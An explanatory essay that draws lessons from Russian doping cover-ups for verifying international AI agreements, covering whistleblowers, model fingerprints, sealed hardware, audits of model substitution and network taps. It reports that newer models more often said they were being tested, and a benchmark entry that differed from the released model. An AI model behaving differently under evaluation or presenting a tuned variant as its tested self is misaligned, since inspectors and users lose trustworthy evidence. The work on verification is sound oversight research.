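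*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that interviews should take place in neutral locations with guarantees of safety. Pound's commission learned why this matters when, after the film, Russian coaches and athletes were told not to speak to its investigators or sign anything. When Robertson read some athletes the transcripts of their own recorded confessions, they did not deny that the voices were theirs but still denied doping. One discus thrower, Evgenia Pecherina, spoke freely in the German film but later gave a different account, when the commission believed that people off camera were influencing her. Interviews may still catch AI staff in contradictions, but people who have rehearsed their answers and expect to go home afterwards can refuse to help.

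*Mechanisms to Verify* also proposes guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers, and rates such programmes as highly feasible within a year. That seems optimistic for asylum, given that the Stepanovs had waited about eight years. A promise of asylum needs a named country that has agreed in advance to take the witness and her family. The treaty's members may be unwilling to do this, because taking in a rival's engineer would look much like recruiting a spy.

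Rewards raise a similar difficulty. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, possibly the 10–30% that US financial regulators pay. This works if a regulator fines a company, but a state that breaks a treaty may never pay anything, so an international office would need its own fund. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also notes that rewards may look like paying another country's citizens to defect.

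Some proposals aim to stop a secret project from recruiting the people it needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that leaders publicly declare that joining a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project to find researchers who would join. Stings could make real recruitment harder, but an employee who has heard of fake recruiters may suspect that the whistleblower line is fake too. Pound's commission noted that people in closed societies already fear that someone is monitoring what they disclose.

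### Would anyone talk?

Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and four received death threats. Half first reported the problem to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% eventually went outside it. Stepanov fits this pattern. He worked for RUSADA, then went to WADA and finally to television.

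These figures cover only people who spoke out, mostly Americans whose cases became famous. An inspector would most like to know how many others saw something and kept quiet, and we can't learn that from them.

The best argument for relying on insiders is that large AI projects need so many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and ran the data centres. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to repeated doping tests.

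| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A government that wants to keep a secret can reduce both numbers. It can choose loyal staff and threaten them, which lowers *p* for everyone at once, and it can divide the work so that few people understand what they are part of.

Several athletes, coaches and testers informed on Russia's programme, although talking was dangerous, but none of the FSB officers who opened the sample bottles seem to have done so. A covert AI project under a security service would probably resemble the FSB's part of the scheme more than RUSADA's. The East German case is also discouraging, because researchers obtained the programme's documents only after the state collapsed.

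On the other hand, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement showed that some AI staff are afraid of what they are building, whereas few Russian chemists can have thought that a steroid cocktail endangered their own families. But signing a public statement with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a secret project alone, and a government could avoid hiring the people who signed.

Automation will probably weaken the argument from numbers, because as AI systems take over more of the research and engineering, a secret project will need fewer people who understand it. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be involved, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. But a maintenance worker may know that a building is full of chips and not know what they are computing. Requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations,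 and to report them, would partly address this. A developer could remove this behaviour from its models, but a person would have to do that and could report it.

Insiders may be most useful for finding undeclared sites, which satellites can easily miss if they are small. In sport, confidential witnesses helped Pound's commission establish that a second Moscow laboratory had helped cover up positive tests by destroying samples. The city government ran this laboratory, which was apparently as capable as the accredited one. The commission never established exactly what it was for, but an outsider with no informants might not have known to ask about it.

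Delay in reporting is a bigger problem in AI than it was in sport. At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick compared with the frauds and other continuing abuses in their sample, which typically lasted about three years. But a hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in less than ten months, so a report made within a year could still come too late. Regular interviews would help, because a frightened employee wouldn't have to decide when to come forward.

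### What makes a tip usable

In 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's internal database covering 2011 to August 2015. The database recorded each sample's arrival and analysis, as well as what users had done in the system. WADA did not have to rely on the whistleblower's honesty, because it could look up the bottle numbers in ADAMS and compare the results. The copy covered thousands of samples, including ones the whistleblower had no reason to care about, and nobody in Moscow could take it back. WADA later used it to detect changes in the version it received from Moscow.

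Stepanov's early warnings were true, but they left most of the investigation to an agency with no investigators. A good tip gives an inspector a place to look and something to compare with a record she already holds. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would know about different kinds of violation. The evidence in the last column is hypothetical.

| What the developer is hiding | Who would know | What an inspector could check |
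|---|---|---|
| A false declaration about a model | Researchers and engineers on the project | Fingerprints of the model that passed the evaluation and of the one in use |
| Forbidden work in a declared data centre | Engineers and the staff who manage the chips | Rack numbers and job logs with start and end times |
| An undeclared data centre | Builders, suppliers, security guards and finance staff | An address, purchase records and chip serial numbers |

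The employee can do all of this without taking a copy of the model, because a fingerprint is enough to show that two files differ. Baker and colleagues would not protect whistleblowers who transfer models, data or code, unless they do so through technology that preserves confidentiality. Developers would not accept the scheme without that restriction.

An informant can also lie, particularly for money. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for claims that inspectors can confirm independently. To confirm a claim, inspectors would need the right to enter a site based on a good tip, before they have proof and without having to tell the accused government who sent it.

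## How can a tester know that the sample, or the AI model, is the right one?

An inspector who follows up a good tip still depends on what people hand her. In anti-doping, that is a urine sample in a glass bottle, which WADA trusted because of its cap. The cap turned in only one direction, and a laboratory had to break it to reach the urine. Once the FSB learned to take a cap off and put it back, an intact cap no longer showed that the bottle had stayed closed.

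### How investigators showed that someone had opened the bottles

McLaren hired a toolmarks examiner, someone who matches scratches to the tools that made them, from a British forensic organisation. The examiner found a way to remove the caps without damage visible to an untrained eye, and did it while McLaren watched. But a microscope showed scratches inside those caps, and the caps from Sochi had similar scratches. Rodchenkov later described the tools he had seen the FSB use, and they resembled the examiner's.

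The investigators also tested the urine. To find urine that the Russians had adjusted with salt or water, a London laboratory measured the salt content and a kidney specialist judged which readings a healthy body could not produce. The team also compared DNA from the urine with DNA from other samples from the same athletes, which it found in laboratories in Stockholm, Cologne and Lausanne.

| Test | Sochi Olympics | Suspect samples WADA took from Moscow | What the test can miss |
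|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches inside the B cap | Marks on all the bottles examined (44 in one passage of the report, 96 in another) | Marks on 25 of 26 | What happened to the urine once the cap was off |
| Salt | 96 samples: 6 too salty, 2 not salty enough | Samples from 3 athletes not salty enough | A swap that needed little adjustment |
| DNA | 16 samples from athletes on the swap list: no mismatch. 12 athletes whom officials added late: 2 women's samples with male DNA | 8 samples with mismatches in one passage, 10 in another | A swap for the athlete's own urine |

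Some of these totals in McLaren's December 2016 report are unreliable. The figure of 96 bottles may be a mistake, because 96 is also the number of salt results. For the Sochi Paralympics, one part of the report lists marks on all 21 caps, but the detailed account lists them on only 18. The examiner could not see the surface of the other three because leaked urine had left sediment on them.

If every bottle examined has scratches, it is hard to know whether scratches are a sign of tampering. The Moscow samples help a little, because Rodchenkov had told the investigators that one of the 26 bottles had not been swapped, and the examiner, who did not know this, found no marks on it. This was a good blind test, but of only one bottle. The other 25 all had marks, but Rodchenkov's list of samples to swap before the inspectors arrived had only 21 entries, so at least four of the marked bottles were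 not on it. The FSB may have opened those on one of its monthly visits, or the marks may sometimes have another cause.

All eight Sochi samples with impossible salt readings also had scratched B bottles, which supports the finding of tampering. But the salt test would have missed a swap that needed only a little added salt.

The DNA test missed the athletes who had prepared best, because the substituted urine was their own, collected on another day. It detected the swaps for two ice hockey players who had joined the scheme late. It also detected swaps made in Moscow after Sochi, when staff used whatever urine was a close enough match. One bottle from a well-known female athlete held urine from two women, about three quarters of it hers.

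After an attack by a security service, the Swiss manufacturer Berlinger redesigned its bottle and released the new model in September 2017. In January 2018 the accredited laboratory in Cologne told WADA that people might be able to open the new bottles by hand after freezing them. Laboratories routinely freeze B samples, and the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics were three weeks away. WADA recommended going back to the previous model, and Berlinger stopped making the new one.

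### Testing old urine with new methods

Testers can also keep a sealed sample until chemists have better methods. The IOC stored urine from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games for this purpose. The Code then allowed eight years to open a case, and it has allowed ten since 2015.

In July 2016 the IOC announced that its first two rounds of retesting had provisionally found banned substances in samples from 60 athletes who competed in Beijing and 38 who competed in London. Laboratories had analysed 840 samples from Beijing and 403 from London. The IOC had concentrated on medal winners and on athletes who might compete in Rio that summer, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many competitors had doped. Retesting of the London samples continued until 2022. It uncovered 73 doping violations in all, and athletes lost 31 medals.

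Much of the improvement came from looking for different traces. The body breaks a steroid down into other compounds, and some of these stay in the urine far longer than the ones chemists used to look for. Rodchenkov's laboratory published a test for the long-lasting traces of the steroid turinabol in 2012, while he was helping Russian athletes avoid such tests. McLaren reports that by December 2016, 11 Russians had failed retests of their London samples, at least six of them for turinabol or stanozolol, another old steroid. Of the 78 athletes Moscow had privately tested before the London Games, 15 won medals there, and 10 of the medalists had already lost theirs.

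The retests worked because Russia never had custody of the London bottles. Better tests would have found little in the protected athletes' Sochi bottles, because the urine in them was clean when it went into storage.

### A ranking with a different model in it

The technical papers on identifying AI models do not discuss doping, so the parallels below are analogies. But AI companies have already had a dispute over whether the model tested was the one available to users.

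LMArena runs a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which ranked near the top. This model was different from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released for anyone to download. In a statement reproduced in a blog post by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed that the entry gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

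In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But readers had no notice that the score came from a different model from the one they could download. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

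Private testing was also common on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 43 unannounced variants of Meta's models across the site's main and vision rankings in early 2025. This resembles East Germany's private screening of its athletes.

Comparing the two Llama files would have shown within minutes that they differed. It would not have settled the argument, because LMArena's rules did not clearly require the entry and the released model to be the same. LMArena has since changed its policy, but an agreement between states would need a clear requirement from the start.

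### What a fingerprint proves

A common way to compute a fingerprint is SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code. If a developer changes one weight out of hundreds of billions, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer can publish it without giving away the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed system for auditing AI services, would have providers publish the code when they deploy a model.

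Comparing the fingerprints of two files shows whether the files are identical, but not how much they differ. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, always changes the fingerprint, and so does compressing the weights so that the model needs less computing power. The new fingerprint is unrelated to the old one whether the change was a trivial correction or months of extra training.

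In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the version that outside evaluators test and the one customers get. A strict rule that the two versions' fingerprints must match would therefore flag many ordinary releases. They suggest keeping a tamper-proof history of each model's changes, which could show that the released version comes from the tested one with only a small number of changes. This record would be useful, but even a short period of fine-tuning can alter how a model behaves, so inspectors should respond to a new fingerprint with at least a shorter repeat of the evaluation.

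A fingerprint of the weights also leaves out the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes that can alter a system's behaviour while the weights stay the same. These include changes to the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some requests to another model. For example, a model that cannot search the web during its evaluation may get a search tool the following week.

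*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes taking fingerprints of these parts as well. The provider would commit to particular versions of the filters, the code that runs the model, and the settings that govern how the model picks each word, and would sign a log entry whenever it changed one. Independent reviewers would judge whether the settings match what the provider has promised. Their review would still be needed because a fingerprint of a filter does not show whether the filter is any good.

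Finally, a fingerprint does not show where the file came from. A tester watches the rower give her sample, but nobody outside the company watches training produce the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest recomputing part of the training run and checking that it gives the same weights.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

A matching file on a disk does not prove that the chips used that file to answer the evaluator's questions. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it and can produce a signed report of what it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) works through a design for a public agency that scores grant applications with AI. Adapted to an inspection, it would go roughly like this:

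1. The agency signs a list of approved fingerprints, for the model, the code, the scoring rules and the instructions, and puts it in a public log. It cannot later redefine what counts as the correct set-up.
2. The hardware computes fingerprints of these parts as it loads them and combines them into one.
3. The processor signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. It includes the time and a fresh random number, which shows that the report is new.
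4. An outside body checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the public list.

Fingerprinting a large model takes time, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does it once, at start-up, and attaches the fingerprint to every later answer. This is reasonable as long as the hardware prevents anyone from changing the weights afterwards.

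The protection seems to slow a model only slightly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or just under 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%, but commercial services normally handle many at a time.

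Security is the larger worry. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the H100's protection worked for only one chip at a time, too few for the largest models, and that Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. In an international inspection, the inspected party owns the building and has time to take the chips apart. MIRI, the research institute where they work, still warned in its March 2026 *Summary* that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. Rodchenkov could not open the B bottles in September 2012, but by February 2013 the FSB had found a way to do it. A government would have at least as much reason to study the chips, and a forged signature might leave no marks to find under a microscope.

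When nobody trusts the hardware, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors with access to the code sit beside the developer's staff during the evaluation. This is possible now, but the inspectors would see much that the developer wants to keep secret.

Unlike a urine sample, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that outputs from newer Claude models, made by Anthropic, more often stated that the model was being tested. Even with a perfect chain of custody, a tester may therefore have the right model but observe unrepresentative behaviour.

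### Keeping a sealed copy

An agreement could require the developer to deposit an encrypted copy of every model that passes its evaluation. Today's tests are poor and later ones will probably be better, which was also the reason for keeping the Beijing urine samples. MIRI says that as of 2026 AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. If evaluators learn next year how to bring out an ability they missed, they could check the stored copy for it.

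Evaluators can run a stored copy of a model as often as they like, whereas each analysis of a urine sample uses some of it up, and a bottle may hold only enough for a few. But the deposit needs to include the code, instructions and filters as well as the weights, or the evaluators will be testing something slightly different from what the public used. Someone also has to keep machines that can run the model. And because a stored model is worth stealing, the choice of who holds the copy is delicate.

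Eight years would be far too long to wait before retesting an AI model. A medal still matters to the runner-up after that long, but a developer may have replaced a model within months, and any harm from it will already have happened. Testers would have to retest models every few months, and also as soon as someone invents a much better test.

The copy should nevertheless stay in storage for years. WADA opened its inquiry more than four years after Stepanov's first warning, and by then the Moscow laboratory had destroyed older negative samples, as the three-month rule allowed. *IMMACULATE* has a similar weakness. The provider records the numbers behind each choice of word, about one kilobyte per token, gives the user a commitment to them, and then faces random audits. If nobody requests an audit within a set time, the provider may delete the record. That is fine for a customer who wants to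 check whether she got what she paid for last week, but an inspectorate takes much longer to become suspicious.

### Is the service running the model it claims?

Once a model is in use, it may run on thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors seldom visit. Inspectors can still send it questions, as any other user can, and check whether the answers look like they came from the right model.

Companies that resell access to AI models show why checking a model's identity is worthwhile. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. They sent prompts designed to tell one model from another. Of the 24 services they checked, 11 did not match the advertised model and another three deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about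 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

The resellers are small, mostly anonymous businesses, and a national AI company under inspection would presumably be more careful. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, and that a service that passes during one period may run a different model in the next.

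The accuracy of such checks depends mainly on how similar the two models are. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a program told different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. When they tried to tell models from compressed copies, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model what it was did not help much either, since it usually gave its family name correctly but not its size. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are far more revealing, but many providers do not release them.

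*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. The surprise of one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the claimed model gave it. For a whole answer,

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(total variance)

An answer that the claimed model wrote should have a *z* near zero, and a *z* above 3 is very unusual. But honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers a little more or less surprising. The auditor therefore adjusts for the average of the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce, she flags the service.

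TokenRhythm tested this method on 26 services presumed to be honest. With 200 requests per audit, none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. It then simulated services that secretly sent one request in ten to a different model. In 13 of 16 simulations, the method raised the alarm at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

In the setting closest to ordinary use, an older release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, went undetected every time at one request in ten and 93% of the time at one in four. When another company served the same release, it was caught 69% of the time at one in ten. Models from a different family were easy to catch. The pattern resembles the DNA results from Sochi, where testing could detect another person's urine but not the athlete's own from a different day. For an AI agreement, a closely related model is the more worrying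 substitute, because an inspector would want to find a model that has had some extra training.

False alarms would also add up. If an inspector audited the honest service most prone to false alarms every month, and the errors were independent, she would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.931¹²) of wrongly accusing it at least once in a year. A failed audit should therefore work like the screening of an A sample, as a reason to look more closely. A signed report from the hardware or a visit would then provide confirmation.

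The method also requires the auditor to have the weights of the claimed model. The TokenRhythm researchers used models that anyone can download, but the weights of the most advanced American models are secret. An inspectorate could run the same check on those models only if it could use the sealed, deposited copy to score the answers.

Brundage and colleagues include statistical checks of this kind in the second of their four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and expected them to be practical by mid-2026. Their top level, which they call "treaty-grade", aims to detect active deception by the company, but in January 2026 they judged it not yet feasible.

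### One model from registration to retest

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron under an agreement that requires an evaluation before use. Heron's fingerprint begins with 4f9a. This example assumes that the secure hardware works.

| Date | What happens | Substitution this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer computes Heron's fingerprint in front of an inspector, who records it | A later claim that some other file was the finished model |
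| 8 March | Secure hardware runs the evaluation and signs the fingerprints of the weights, code, instructions and filters | A weaker model in Heron's place, or stricter filters for the test alone |
| 9 March | The inspector computes the fingerprint of the deposited copy before sealing it | A different file in the store |
| 1 April | Heron goes into use, and each server signs a report of what it has loaded | An untested model, or changed settings, under Heron's name |
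| Monthly | The inspector sends 200 ordinary requests and scores the answers against the sealed copy | A different model answering some of the requests |
| 10 June | The developer fine-tunes Heron, and the servers report a fingerprint beginning with b207 | A modified model that nobody has tested |
| December | The inspector checks that the sealed copy still gives 4f9a, then runs newer tests on it | A swap inside the store |

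The June entry will probably cause the most arguments. The developer may have fixed only a minor fault, but the fingerprint cannot show whether it changed anything else. The agreement has to specify in advance whether b207 can stay in use while evaluators test it. If it can, the developer benefits from the delay, as did the athletes who paid world athletics officials to postpone their bans.

There is a more serious gap before 1 March. Developers keep many versions of their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Heron could pass every check in the table, with every signature genuine, while the company runs a stronger, unregistered model on its own chips for its own staff. To find the second model, an inspector would have to notice that the company has done more computing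 than Heron accounts for, and the records of that computing belong to the company.

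## Can an inspector rely on records kept by the inspected party?

A company's records of its own computing are useful to an inspector only if nobody has changed them. WADA faced this problem with the Moscow laboratory. The laboratory's own database was the best evidence of which athletes it had protected, and from 2016 a Russian police agency controlled access to the data.

### Russia hands over the database

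WADA received the whistleblower's copy of the database in October 2017. The copy listed positive screens that the laboratory had never confirmed or entered in ADAMS, as McLaren had described. To bring cases against athletes, WADA also wanted the laboratory's own version, the instrument files behind each result and the stored urine. WADA made access to them a condition for reinstating RUSADA, which had been non-compliant since 2015.

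Russian officials answered in November that they could not release the samples, because the Investigative Committee was treating them as evidence in a criminal case. They did not mention the data. In September 2018 the sports minister, Pavel Kolobkov, offered to provide a copy of the data, but only under the committee's supervision and only after WADA reinstated RUSADA. WADA reinstated it on 20 September, on condition that authentic data arrive by 31 December.

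A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December and came home without the data because the two sides could not agree on the terms of access. A second team worked in the laboratory from 10 to 17 January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes.

Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019) calls RUSADA's reinstatement a gamble. Without it, WADA might never have got the data. But British supervisors left the laboratory when RUSADA was reinstated, and WADA had given the Russian authorities three months' notice of exactly which records it wanted.

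### What changed before and during the copying

WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne studied the copied disks for much of 2019. WADA alleged nine kinds of alteration, including back-dating and missing command logs. The Court of Arbitration for Sport found that the events described below had happened, and it did not need to rule on the rest.

| Date | False date set on the system clock | What happened to the data |
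|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2018, as the first WADA team arrived | 12 November 2015, then 11 August 2015 | Deletion of at least 450 database backups; overwriting of the main disk's free space with zeros; formatting of the second disk; removal of these commands from the logs |
| 1–9 January 2019 | None | Deletion of 19,982 files and folders from the server and the instrument computers |
| 8 January | 23 May 2015 | Replacement of the database with an older version; deletion of 632 database files |
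| 9 January | None | Deletion of the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January, as the second team arrived | None | Deletion of 101 records of instrument runs and 137 PDFs |
| 16 January, during the copying | 19 August 2015 | Formatting of a disk on another server; overwriting of free space there |

Setting the system clock back gave new and altered files dates from 2015, so they appeared untouched since the doping scheme ended. On 8 January 2019, someone tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, setting the clock to 1 August 2019.

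The deletions were selective. According to the Sports Integrity Initiative, 133 of the deleted PDFs from 2012 to 2015 contained results for doping samples, and 121 of those showed suspected steroids. In 2012 the laboratory ran a series of tests to track how quickly steroids left athletes' bodies. The 38 suspicious results from this series that McLaren had published were missing from the 2019 database, but 17 that he had not published were still there. Whoever removed the 38 apparently worked from WADA's list of evidence.

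Some results had changed as well. The experts recovered two backups, from 6 and 9 January. In the later one, an athletics competitor's testosterone ratio from 2013 had fallen to a level that would not raise suspicion, and a skater's positive result from 2012, which the laboratory had confirmed, had disappeared.

### Messages planted to blame Rodchenkov

The database also included a message board with about 11,000 messages between staff. In August 2019 Kolobkov wrote to WADA that Russian experts had found messages about money on the board. These messages seemed to show Rodchenkov and his assistant, Timofey Sobolevsky, inventing positive tests to extort payments from athletes. As WADA (2021) notes in its summary of the award, the messages supported the Russian claim that the cover-up had been Rodchenkov's private business and not the state's.

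WADA's experts compared the 2019 version of the message board with the whistleblower's earlier copy. Three messages had different contents, ten existed only in the 2019 version, and 25 existed only in the earlier copy. In the earlier copy, a June 2013 message from Evgeny Kudryavtsev, who handled the swapped bottles at Sochi, read "OK". In the 2019 version, the sender was Rodchenkov, and he was telling Sobolevsky to "take your Bonus home". In one of the messages missing from the 2019 version, Kudryavtsev asked a colleague to portion out about 15 "pre-departure samples" for analysis. WADA saw this as evidence that he had helped to screen athletes before they travelled. By 2019 Kudryavtsev was a key witness against Rodchenkov in other cases.

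Comparing two copies does not show which one is forged. In a 13-page reply, summarised by the Sports Integrity Initiative, Russia argued that the whistleblower's copy might be the manipulated one. RUSADA's expert added that nobody could verify where it came from, and WADA withheld some of its files to protect the source.

The experts therefore looked for evidence on the Moscow disks themselves. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's note of where the file is, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Filling the free space with zeros destroys these remains, but the panel lists no such wipe of the main disk after December, which may be why traces of the January changes survived. The experts found three:

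- A deleted log of changes still had the original wording of the three altered messages, and it matched the whistleblower's copy.
- The database numbered messages in the order staff sent them, but the altered ones were out of sequence.
- A longer text had not fitted into the space of the one it replaced, so the database had stored it in two pieces. The experts saw this nowhere else.

They dated the changes to between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019. At the hearing, WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert how text from a forged copy could have got into the deleted space of a Moscow disk, and the expert had no explanation. The panel, which called the manipulation "breathtaking in its audacity", then accepted the whistleblower's copy as evidence for the ten added and 25 missing messages too.

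The panel said it could have found against RUSADA without the whistleblower's copy. But WADA had learned from the copy what to ask for and where to look, and the copy preserved messages that someone had removed from the original. It was useful in both ways because nobody in Moscow could change it.

### Maintenance or cover-up?

RUSADA did not dispute most of these events, but called them ordinary maintenance. Mochalov, the laboratory's system administrator and the husband of its director, stated in writing that the system had been unstable. He said that a predecessor had told him to deal with this by setting the clock to a random date in 2015, and that he had then cleared the log to avoid confusion. Russian experts added that he had deleted the backups to free disk space.

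The panel did not believe this. The disk was about 93% empty, and a technical report that RUSADA itself had filed found no sign of instability. WADA's experts found no similar clear-outs in earlier Januaries. Most importantly, WADA and the Russian authorities had exchanged letters about keeping the data intact, yet nobody had told WADA about any repairs. The panel considered this enough on its own to reject Mochalov's account. He never faced questions about it. On the eve of the hearing, the panel heard that he had severe pneumonia, but it saw no medical evidence.

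The Investigative Committee of Russia disagreed, saying that its own examination had shown the data to be genuine, and that Rodchenkov and others had altered the database. It pointed to remote logins from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. The last login on record was in June 2016, so these logins cannot explain changes made in the winter of 2018–19. The committee also said that staff had kept their access to the data because the laboratory was still operating. This is probably true, but it weakens the committee's reason for withholding the data from WADA, which was to protect it as evidence.

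In October 2019 the ministry sent WADA another hard drive. WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered its contents too, only days earlier. The panel attributed the manipulation to "the Russian authorities", though WADA never identified the individuals. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of taking part, but the panel still found RUSADA non-compliant.

### How many cases were damaged?

WADA had picked out 298 athletes with suspicious results. According to TASS, which quotes WADA's report, 145 of these cases were weakened, 116 by discrepancies in the database and 29 by missing instrument files or PDFs. WADA still sent files on all 298 athletes to the responsible sports bodies, as Swimming World's *World Anti-Doping Agency Concluded Its Investigation Into 298 Russian Athletes* reports.

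The damage now looks smaller than it did in 2019. By April 2026 anti-doping organisations had used the Moscow data and samples to help impose 302 sanctions on 291 Russian athletes, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). One reason is that WADA's experts recovered large amounts of the altered and deleted data (SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned*). The 291 may include athletes outside the original 298, so more than seven may have escaped, and the panel thought nobody would ever know how many did.

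### What fingerprints would have changed in Moscow

WADA got its copy through luck and one person's courage, and the copy did not deter anyone from altering the records. The Investigative Committee knew by November 2017, a year before the alterations, that WADA had the copy, and was already calling it unreliable.

Suppose instead that, from 2012, the laboratory had been required to send WADA a fingerprint of each finished instrument file and of that day's database backup every night. WADA would have received a few lines of characters that revealed nothing about any athlete. In January 2019, it could have computed fingerprints of the files it copied and compared them with the ones it had received. A backup with a changed testosterone ratio or a planted message would have failed the comparison immediately. RUSADA could not have complained that the copy was unverified, because the laboratory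 itself would have supplied the fingerprints.

Fingerprints would have let WADA detect that a file had been deleted, but not recover it. Knowing that a file is missing is enough to act against the agency, but not against the athlete whose result was in it. The inspected party therefore also has to keep the files, and a missing file has to count as a failed inspection.

Fingerprints also don't expose entries that were false from the start. After a "save" order, staff changed the database to match the false result in ADAMS. That night's fingerprint would have been taken from the false version, so an inspector checking years later would have found that everything matched.

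Earlier fingerprints would have helped with some of these cases. In October 2013 the list of athletes to save arrived around half a day after the chemists had reported their suspicions. If the instruments had sent out a fingerprint of each reading within minutes, staff could not have altered that reading afterwards. But they could still have put clean urine into the machine, as they did at Sochi. An outsider can detect that only by examining the physical evidence or reanalysing an untouched sample.

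### Checking a data centre without its logs

The AI proposals that follow do not discuss doping, so the comparison is an analogy. An operator's log of the jobs its chips have run is like the Moscow database. The operator can edit the log later, or falsely record a training job as "inference" from the start.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a way to check declared work without trusting this log. He calls the design a working draft and wants experts to find its mistakes. He assumes that a government and all its companies may be cheating together, and that the inspecting government would like to steal their secrets.

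His main tool is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Suppose an operator declares that a few hundred chips spent 3 March answering users' questions with Heron, the model from the earlier example. The check would go like this:

1. Questions and answers travel through a monitored glass fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to the tap.
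2. The tap computes a fingerprint of each batch of traffic without interpreting it, and sends only the fingerprints to the inspector.
3. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and recomputes the fingerprints, to make sure the tap is not leaking secrets.
4. The inspector stores the fingerprints. The operator stores the traffic and writes a declaration of what each stretch of it was.
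5. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the traffic behind them.
6. The traffic goes to a sealed room inside the data centre. In it are three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each checks that the traffic matches the fingerprints.
7. Each set of computers runs the same questions through Heron again, to see whether the recorded answers come out.
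8. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and the traffic stays inside.

If the operator cannot produce the traffic, or produces traffic that does not match, it has failed. If Heron gives different answers, the declaration may be false or something may have broken. If the three sets of computers produce different results, no verdict is released from the room and an investigation begins.

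The rerun in step 7 catches entries that were false from the start. If the operator records an untested model's answer as Heron's, rerunning Heron will usually not reproduce it. The equivalent in sport is reanalysing a stored sample in a laboratory that the suspect does not control.

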